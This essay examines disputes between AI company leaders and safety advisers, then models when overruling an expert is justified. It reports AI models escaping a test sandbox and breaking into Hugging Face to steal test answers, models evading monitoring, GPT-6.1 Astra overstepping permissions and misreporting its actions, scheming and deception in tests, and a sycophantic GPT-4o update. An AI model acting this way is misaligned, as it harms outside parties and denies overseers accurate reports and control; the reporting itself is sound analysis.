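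Microsoft ran the Indian test before the joint board had reviewed GPT-4. The company tested the model through its Bing search engine in 2022 without telling users, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, testified about the test in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused them of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports Campbell's testimony that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 through Bing in India before the joint board had evaluated it.

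Microsoft has changed its account of the Indian test. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India had apparently encountered Bing's new chatbot months before it made news in February 2023. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". According to Madhyamam, the company first denied the story about GPT-4 and later confirmed it. The Indian test is therefore the best-supported claim in the dispute, but on this account it was Microsoft, not OpenAI's leaders, that bypassed the joint board.

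The accusations against Altman are about what he told other people. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes two of them. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also failed to tell the directors about the Indian test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a similar account of the approvals from the New Yorker reporter Ronan Farrow, in which Toner asked for documentation and found no approval for the most controversial features. Both accounts may originate with Toner, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

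Futurism's *Under Oath* reports a separate accusation from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman incorrectly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Murati and Toner describe different statements to different people, so a single mistake, such as relying on a subordinate who said the review had gone well, can't explain both. Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her some interest in how OpenAI looks, but she risked a perjury charge if she lied.

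The directors had other complaints about what they weren't told. Toner said in 2024 that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, according to the summary of Hagey's account. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified to growing doubts about whether the directors were meaningfully overseeing the company's commercial arm, Piedmont Exedra reported.

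OpenAI's answer at the trial was mostly about Musk. It argued that the lawsuit was primarily an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Murati's account could be accurate even if both claims are true.

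The directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Their successors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and it concluded in March 2024 that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is the most useful evidence on OpenAI's side, since it counts against the popular story that the directors fired Altman over a dangerous model. It doesn't settle whether he gave them accurate information about the joint board, and they would have had good reason to lose trust in him if he didn't.

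### The well-being council and erotic chat

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The council is separate from the Safety Advisory Group, and its members study subjects such as mental health and child development. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI says the members' role is to advise and ask questions, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* counts eight members. OpenAI's page listed only six by June 2026, so two appear to have left.

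Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says the post caught his staff off guard. The council had first met only the week before, but OpenAI had already consulted many of its members informally that year about matters such as parental controls, so it could have asked them about erotica before Altman's post.

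Altman defended the plan on principle. The company wanted to "treat adult users like adults", and when critics objected he wrote that it was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported. He compared the policy to age limits for films. Most of the council's objections concerned psychological risks, such as lonely people becoming dependent on a chatbot that offers erotica. Psychologists know something about these risks, although they have no special authority over whether adults should be free to read erotica.

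Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. Council members expressed strong reservations, and OpenAI told them it was going ahead anyway. At a meeting in January 2026, the members were unanimous and furious. They warned that users could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the X-rated chats. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder writes that the council "voted" unanimously, but the Journal's account of the meeting mentions no vote. Altman had bypassed the council in October, but OpenAI had since heard its advice, so this time the company overruled it in the strict sense.

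The warning about minors depended partly on how accurately OpenAI could identify them. The company planned to keep them out with software that predicts a user's age, but people familiar with the matter told the Journal that at one point it misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would let roughly 12 million of them through, though not all would seek out erotica. A company can normally lower the rate by setting the software to classify more uncertain cases as minors, but it then misclassifies more adults. The 12 per cent therefore reflects a choice between the two kinds of error as well as the quality of the software.

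OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof. A comparison with the industry doesn't show that the rate is acceptable for this use. The company also said the feature would produce written "smut" rather than pornography, with no erotic images, voice or video. It said it trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships with users and would monitor the feature's long-term effects.

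Altman had planned to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025, and OpenAI then moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again. It explained that other improvements to ChatGPT had higher priority and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. The Journal's sources said that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed.

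Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI now said that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. This is close to what the council had been worried about, but the council was not the only source of pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes engineers who found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which proved hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project served the company's mission. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and the Next Web thought this may have been the decisive objection. The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. (The Next Web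 puts the age system's error rate at about 10 per cent, but as a share of all users, so the figure doesn't necessarily contradict the Journal's.)

The feature had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI also uses its age prediction for a teenage version of ChatGPT, launched in August, that avoids romantic language. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that the company would enrol every under-18 it could detect.

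OpenAI still seems to have trouble detecting teenage users. The nonprofit Common Sense Media registered test accounts as adults and sent 982 messages over a week with signs that the user was a teenager, including statements that they were 13. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that ChatGPT acknowledged the ages but never switched the accounts to the teenage version. OpenAI says its system also uses signals such as account age and patterns of use, so a week of scripted messages may not be a fair test of how it treats real teenagers. But a 13-year-old who gives their age is about the easiest case to detect, and OpenAI would need a much better system, or identity document checks, before it could offer erotica only to adults.

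### What the cases have in common

Smith and Altman each made a public promise before consulting their advisers. Following advice against it would then have meant an embarrassing retreat, which made it harder for advisers to argue their case. The Indian test was different because Microsoft told the public nothing, but secrecy can exclude advisers as effectively as a surprise announcement.

Neither Axon's board nor OpenAI's council appears to have had a right to a reasoned reply. Shareholder critics of Axon complained that Smith wouldn't commit to heeding the new council either. A company could promise to answer objections in writing and still make every decision itself. If OpenAI had owed its council such an answer in January, the company would have had to state what share of minors it was prepared to let through, and the council could have disputed the figure.

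Advisers also had trouble finding out what the companies were doing. Axon's board had been promised consultation, but when Smith ignored that promise, the chair could only plead with him. The joint safety board depended on Microsoft to bring it the model. OpenAI's directors were better placed because they could demand documents. According to Farrow, Toner discovered the missing approvals by doing so. But she had to suspect something first, and a director might still have to under OpenAI's current rules.

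These weaknesses did not necessarily cause the outcomes. Axon's board had the same limited powers when it persuaded the company to give up facial recognition, which Axon could presumably have sold to many police forces. The difference may have been Smith's attachment to the drones, which he had promoted in a 2019 book. Consultation rules don't change how much a chief executive wants something, though they may make it more awkward to ignore the advice.

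Three cases are also too few to show how often leaders bypass their advisers. These became public because advisers resigned, sources talked to reporters, or former staff testified in a lawsuit. When an executive quietly takes the advice and cancels a product, it usually goes unreported. Some drug regulators' advisory committees vote in public, so researchers can count how often the regulator disagrees, but nobody has a comparable record for AI companies. Two of the three cases also involve OpenAI, and what they share may be specific to that company.

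It is also hard to judge from these cases whether the advisers were right. Axon had sold no Taser drones by late 2023 and OpenAI has not launched its erotic chat, so neither warning has been tested. The Indian test went ahead, but a few strange conversations with a search engine are little evidence of whether a proper review would have found a reason to stop it. These disputes were about smaller harms than a mass-casualty attack. An executive who overrules psychologists about erotica might take a warning about bioweapons more seriously, or might dismiss it more easily because nobody has yet been hurt.

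## What happened when executives and safety teams disagreed about a model?

In four well-documented disputes at Google and OpenAI, executives went ahead. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 2023 after reviewers had recommended against it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024 after one hurried week of tests, and in 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that had made some of its testers uneasy. In 2026 it kept testing new models that two employees thought it wasn't monitoring properly. In a fifth case, in September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in the company's own safety tests, though it isn't clear that anyone there wanted to release it.

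The advisers in these cases worked for the people they were advising. But most had tested or reviewed the product themselves, and they knew more about it than Axon's ethics board or OpenAI's well-being council could have.

### Bard and GPT-4o

Google was in a hurry in early 2023 because OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months before. The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed Google's AI products recommended against launching Bard because they had concluded that it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, who directed the company's Responsible Innovation group, reportedly removed the recommendation from their assessment and played down the risks. Gennai told the paper that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether to proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list.

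Gennai told Bloomberg in a statement that she passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public that March. Both Gennai and the reviewers say she changed the document, and her point about the reviewers' role would explain why she may have removed their recommendation. They disagree about whether her other changes made the assessment more accurate. Comparing the two drafts would do much to settle this, but neither is public. If she did remove the recommendation, the senior leaders could have approved Bard without knowing that the reviewers opposed the launch.

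A year later, people at OpenAI disagreed about how much time to spend testing GPT-4o before its release. The model was the first big test of the company's new *Preparedness Framework*, and leaders had set a launch date in May 2024. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers fit the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post.

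A representative of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he conceded that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that it could start as soon as the finished model arrived. In April he had also agreed with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

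The fallback plan was a good idea because testers who found a problem days before the launch would only have had to ask for a different version, whereas testers in that position usually have to ask their bosses to cancel the launch. But the plan helped only if a week was long enough to find the problem, and the team had already warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI was treating the procedure as an afterthought. Their concern still applies even though GPT-4o passed, because a more dangerous model might get the same hurried week.

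OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. It also promised to allow more time in future. The following spring, the Financial Times reported that testers sometimes had only days to test newer models, compared with months in the past. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. Before the release, the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and in May published an account that described this decision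 as the wrong call.

The favourable numbers were less independent than they looked. People tend to like flattering answers, so a trial of what users like will favour a model that flatters them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so the testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't look better as the model became more sycophantic.

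OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when nobody could measure them well and the user trials looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to people who test a model by talking to it, and let some users try updates early. In principle, an expert's hunch can now hold up a release, but someone in charge must still judge how strong the hunch has to be.

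### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, autumn 2026) describes the emails. Executives answered that the tests needed to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the full article as carried by DT Next. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures.

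The executives read the warning in these emails and decided against it, so they overruled it in the strict sense, although the article's headline suggests they ignored it. They seem to have settled the matter by replying. The article doesn't identify the executives who replied, or mention the Safety Advisory Group or any other formal review. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, were responsible for many day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

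Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports OpenAI's first account of the incident, which began with a cybersecurity test. Two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, were taking the test in a closed environment. They escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

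The emails are good evidence that executives heard the worry in time and chose speed. They also weaken OpenAI's later explanation. Monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped, and the company's chief scientist said they had underestimated what it could do. That may well be true, but the two employees didn't need to predict a break-in to see that someone ought to be watching the tests, and monitoring is most useful when people have misjudged a model.

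It is much harder to show that the executives' reply caused the break-in. The advice would have prevented it only if engineers had extended monitoring to this test before July, the monitor had identified the escape, and someone had then stopped the models before they reached Hugging Face. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success, which is an invented figure, the chance of all three succeeding would have been about 51 per cent.

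Better monitoring would probably have helped in July, though it might still have failed. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, so anyone who received an alert would have had plenty of time to act. But in September, after strengthening its safeguards, OpenAI found that its latest model had got past them and reached the internet. When the company reviewed its records, it discovered other unauthorised internet access that it had missed at the time.

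The Times reporters saw the messages, but they rely on the employees, who remain anonymous, for the claim that no new protection followed. The Times is also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the article discloses. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the paper that the company took safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In his published remarks, he didn't dispute that the emails exist or explain why the executives refused.

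Outside security researchers described similar treatment. In July, a company called Hacktron told OpenAI that it had used an Anthropic model to help find a flaw that gave access to OpenAI's systems and could have exposed employees' Slack messages. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, said that his report of a flaw exposing users' chat logs languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. These complaints support the employees' claim that OpenAI was slow to act on security warnings. They have little bearing on how the models escaped, because a flaw that exposes office messages is a different problem from an unmonitored test.

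In February 2026, according to Nolan, safety experts outside OpenAI accused the company of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that its own policy required. These protections are meant to catch a model that deceives or works against its developers when staff use it heavily inside the company. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models with both a High level of cyber ability and the capacity to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that capacity.

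OpenAI's reading may have been right for that model, but the July models seem to have met both conditions. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that made the February complaint, asked where the safeguards were now. The earlier argument had been about whether a rule applied to one model, and winning it gave OpenAI no reason to put the safeguards in place before a model plainly needed them.

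Johnson and other critics thought the July models had probably reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnson also noted that the definition of Critical was vague about how serious the exploited flaws had to be. OpenAI didn't say whether it agreed with the critics when Fortune asked directly. It promised a technical report and a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

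By November OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal use that involved tools, which is close to what the two employees appear to have wanted. A model also now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it reaches customers. These reviews may give worried employees a better way to object than writing to an executive.

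### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September, the day before its developer conference, it confirmed that it would not. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but worse at respecting limits. It sometimes continued without the user's permission and tried to use outside tools even when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* adds that the model was more deceptive in internal tests and didn't always accurately report what it had done.

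Overstepping is more serious when the assistant also misreports what it did, because a user who could have corrected it may never find out that there was anything to correct.

OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, according to the Times article, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said who made the decision, or whether anyone put a formal recommendation in writing. The *Preparedness Framework* leaves release decisions to the chief executive or someone they designate, so Altman may have accepted Jain's advice, or Jain may have had the authority to decide. The framework's procedure may also have played no part, because it covers a short list of severe dangers, whereas overstepping and misreporting look more like the behaviour problems that OpenAI promised in 2025 to treat as grounds for blocking a launch.

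There is no public sign that any executive argued for releasing the model, so this may be a case where leaders and safety staff agreed, even though the leaders had a commercial reason to disagree. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He expected sceptics to dismiss the announcement as a way of making the model sound powerful. But investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so it would have been a risky publicity stunt.

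Other circumstances made it easier than usual for OpenAI to withhold the model. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* recounts that OpenAI's agents had recently intruded on an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Altman had called for slower development earlier that month. Releasing a model known to be worse at staying within its limits would have been hard to defend. If there had been no recent incidents and the fault hadn't been in the news, executives might have overruled a safety team that raised the same concern.

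OpenAI had also slowed the release of the original Astra in August because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plans to the administration.

The shelving was also brief. OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions, and on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, it released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported. Because of the researchers' objection, OpenAI lost its October launch and perhaps a month or so of sales of a better model. The loss was real but much smaller than if OpenAI had abandoned the model, and it doesn't show what OpenAI would do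 if its researchers asked for a year's delay.

The decision didn't necessarily stop OpenAI from using GPT-6.1 Astra itself, and the company didn't tell reporters whether it would go on testing the model internally. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it had "an extremely high bar" for those it shipped to users. Most of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents had happened during its own tests, not during customer use, and a high bar for release would not have protected Hugging Face.

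Outsiders can't tell how strict OpenAI's standard is, either. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had invented fake identities to deceive software developers. GPT-6 Astra often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, or the standard may have risen in the meantime, but nobody outside the company can tell which without the scores and the pass mark.

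Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but thought a private company should not be making it. He argued that rivals have every incentive to release their own models while a cautious company waits, and that the public has only OpenAI's word that it will fix the faults. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. His objection doesn't depend on anyone at OpenAI having behaved badly, because the company would have been equally entitled to release the model if Altman had rejected the researchers' advice.

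### Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked Apollo Research to test an early version for deception. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic continued training the model and released a later version, which it judged to be much better. It published both Apollo's advice and its own response in the safety report that came with the release. By contrast, most of what outsiders know about the OpenAI cases came from reporters or from explanations OpenAI had to give after a failure.

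In 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model only to approved organisations instead of releasing it to the public. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, it is hard to tell whether this followed a disagreement. Restricting access can be a compromise between people who want to release a model and people who don't, or it can be everyone's first choice.

Better evidence of disagreement comes from November 2026, when Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers at both companies were struggling to control unreleased models, and some thought such models should never leave the lab. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, several employees felt that executives did not grasp how severe the risks were and feared they would put profit before safety.

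This was a fear about future decisions, and the accounts of the Axios report don't describe an executive rejecting a particular recommendation. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Axios neither named the employees nor included a response from executives to the charge about profits. The employees also disagreed with each other. Some thought researchers could still fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports. An executive who overruled the second group might therefore have been following the first group's advice.

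Executives took different sides. Two days before the Axios report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until researchers had reliable ways to control them. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. It didn't say whether executives or security staff had proposed the delay, or how long it lasted.

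The best-documented dispute at Meta was over how its chatbot companions talk to minors. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against the company. Meta's safety staff had warned that the companions could hold romantic or sexual conversations with minors. According to the filing, Mark Zuckerberg rejected tighter limits the staff wanted. Meta said that the state had picked its documents selectively, and that they showed Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chats away from younger users. That month Meta suspended teenagers' access to the companions while it built a new version. These documents are stronger evidence than an anonymous source, but the state's lawyers chose which ones to quote.

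The evidence from xAI is thinner. CNN reported in January 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Elon Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on the image generator in Grok, xAI's chatbot. Soon afterwards users were posting large numbers of sexualised pictures that Grok had made of real people on the social network X. Several members of xAI's small safety team left around the same time. No recommendation from any of them to Musk about the image generator has become public.

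There seems to be no comparable account of Google DeepMind from 2025 or 2026, but its leaders and safety staff may still have disagreed. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, which presumably gave leaders and safety staff at all three companies reasons to disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told the Times that bad security was in some sense "an OpenAI-specific problem", though he didn't think the others were much better.

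### Why the public record is lopsided

Disputes are more likely to become public if they end badly. After an accident, reporters look for people who warned about it, and those people have a reason to talk. When a tester finds a fault and a manager agrees to fix it, there is nothing to leak, and often nobody records the exchange.

An example with invented figures shows how far this can distort the picture. Suppose safety staff at various companies object to a release 100 times. Leaders follow the advice 70 times and overrule it 30 times, and 3 of those 30 releases go badly. Reporters hear about 2 of the 3 bad releases, 2 of the 27 overrulings that did no harm, and 1 of the 70 cases in which leaders followed the advice. Of the five disputes the public then knows about, leaders overruled their advisers in four, and two of those four releases went badly. Leaders appear to overrule advice 80 per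 cent of the time, with bad results in half of those cases, when the true figures are 30 per cent and 10 per cent.

We could also see the same five cases if companies had overruled their advisers 90 times out of 100 and kept most of those decisions private. We can't determine from the number of known cases which of these is closer to the truth without knowing how likely each kind of dispute was to become public, and nobody has measured that.

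OpenAI revealed its testers' doubts about the 2025 GPT-4o update because the update had failed in front of millions of people and the company owed them an explanation. If the model had been slightly less flattering, OpenAI would probably have kept it, and nobody outside would have learned that the testers were uneasy. The emails before the Hugging Face incident became public in a similar way. Employees at a company as large as OpenAI probably send many worried emails that no incident follows. To know how much these two warnings should have alarmed the executives, one would need to know how many similar warnings they received in an ordinary month.

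Other factors, however, make overruled objections harder to find. Companies like to publicise their restraint, so outsiders hear about a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra more readily than about one that was released despite objections and caused no visible trouble. Employees who lost an argument may also keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have deepened that fear (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' reasons). Some harms also develop slowly or can't be traced to one model, so nobody looks for an old warning.

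Counts by company are also hard to interpret. OpenAI appears in most of the cases here, perhaps because it overrules its staff more often than its competitors do, or because its staff talk to reporters more. It has also faced more lawsuits and investigations than most of its rivals, and these have revealed internal arguments that would otherwise have stayed private.

Outside assessors could eventually produce a fairer sample, because they see a company's work whether or not anything has gone wrong. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the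 cuts affect its conclusions. Such terms matter because in an earlier pilot, METR said, OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share, as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports.

The restriction that matters most for disputes is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This caution is reasonable, since an employee can be mistaken about why an executive made a decision. But if the two settled a disagreement in conversation, there may be no other evidence of it, and Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

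## When is a leader right to overrule an expert?

Tarn, the invented company from earlier sections, has a new model called Tarn 6, and the figures here are invented too. Releasing it now instead of waiting for a version with better safeguards would earn Tarn an extra $200 million, but it might also lead to a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. Since $200 million is 2 per cent of $10 billion, releasing now pays on average only if it raises the probability of such an attack by less than 2 percentage points. The head of safety estimates the increase at 5 percentage points and advises waiting. The chief executive estimates it at 0.5 percentage points and wants to release.

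Releasing gains $150 million on average if she is right about the probability ($200 million minus 0.5 per cent of $10 billion) and loses $300 million if he is right. They disagree only about a fact, so an obvious compromise is to give their estimates equal weight, though whether the result favours releasing depends on how she combines them.

If Tarn takes the plain average of 5 and 0.5 per cent, she gets 2.75 per cent and should wait. She could instead average the log odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 5 per cent is 1 to 19 and 0.5 per cent is 1 to 199. Averaging their logarithms amounts to multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. This gives about 1 to 61, or 1.6 per cent, and by this method Tarn should release.

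| Estimate Tarn uses | Added probability of attack | Average result of releasing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's | 0.5% | Gain of $150 million | Release |
| Average of log odds | 1.6% | Gain of $40 million | Release |
| Average of probabilities | 2.75% | Loss of $75 million | Wait |
| Head of safety's | 5% | Loss of $300 million | Wait |

The chief executive doesn't have to weight the two estimates equally. With a plain weighted average, she should wait if the adviser's weight exceeds one third, because a third of the way from 0.5 to 5 per cent is 2 per cent. If she averages log odds instead, his weight has to exceed about 60 per cent.

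### Choosing between the averages

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average for someone who thinks that one of two experts is roughly right but can't tell which. If the true figure is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent, the probability of an attack is 2.75 per cent. The essay also argues that probabilities are the right scale for making decisions, which suits Tarn's case because the expected loss rises in direct proportion to the probability.

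Averaging log odds also lets anyone who gives a very small probability strongly influence the result. If the chief executive said 0.05 per cent instead of 0.5, the plain average would fall only from 2.75 to about 2.5 per cent, but the log-odds average would fall from 1.6 to 0.5 per cent. A leader who wanted to release the model could therefore win the argument by claiming to be more certain.

Readers raised good objections in the comments on the essay. One imagined nine people who say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The plain average is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another pointed out that on Metaculus, a forecasting site, averaging log odds has predicted the answers to single yes-or-no questions better than averaging probabilities. That is a good reason to use log odds for a crowd of forecasters answering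 ordinary questions, but it is weaker evidence about two people at one company who disagree about a rare disaster.

Both averages can be wrong if the two people have seen different evidence. Suppose both started at 1 per cent. The safety tests then raised his estimate to 5 per cent, while she lowered hers to 0.5 per cent after learning that most buyers would be banks that monitor their own systems. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she should apply both. His multiplies the odds by about 5 and hers roughly halves them, which brings the probability to about 2.6 per cent, so Tarn should wait. If they had both started at 2 per cent and reached the same two estimates, the combined figure would be 1.3 per cent, and Tarn should release. Asking each other where they started and what they have learned since would therefore help them more than arguing about formulas.

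### What another test would be worth

The chief executive could also pay for more evidence. Suppose she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent, and a perfect test would show which. Without the test she should wait. If she runs it, she has an even chance of learning that the risk is low, and she would then release the model and gain $150 million on average. The test is therefore worth running if it costs no more than $75 million, including any sales Tarn loses while the testers work.

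Real tests make mistakes. If this test gives the right answer four times in five, a reassuring result lowers her estimate to 1.4 per cent and makes releasing worth $60 million. She has an even chance of getting that result, so the test is worth $30 million. If the test is right less than two thirds of the time, even a reassuring result leaves her estimate above 2 per cent. She would then wait whatever the result, so she shouldn't pay for the test.

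If she instead trusts her own judgement more and gives the adviser a weight of only 20 per cent, her estimate is 1.4 per cent and releasing today is worth $60 million, which favours overruling him. But she still sees a one in five chance that he is right, in which case releasing would lose $300 million on average. A perfect test would let her avoid that loss, so it is worth another $60 million to her, and the less reliable test is worth $24 million. She would therefore be wrong to overrule him before running a test, unless the test costs more than it is worth. She could skip it only if she gave his view almost no weight.

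### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists measure how far people follow advice with a figure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the chief executive starts at 0.5 per cent, hears 5 per cent from her adviser and moves to 1.4 per cent, the weight is 0.9 ÷ 4.5, or 0.2. A weight of 0 means she ignored him, and a weight of 1 means she adopted his figure.

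*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets from 17,296 participants. In a typical experiment, someone estimates a quantity such as the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. The average weight given to advice was 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), which means people moved 39 per cent of the way towards the adviser's estimate. A chief executive who gave her head of safety that weight would arrive at about 2.3 per cent and narrowly decide to wait.

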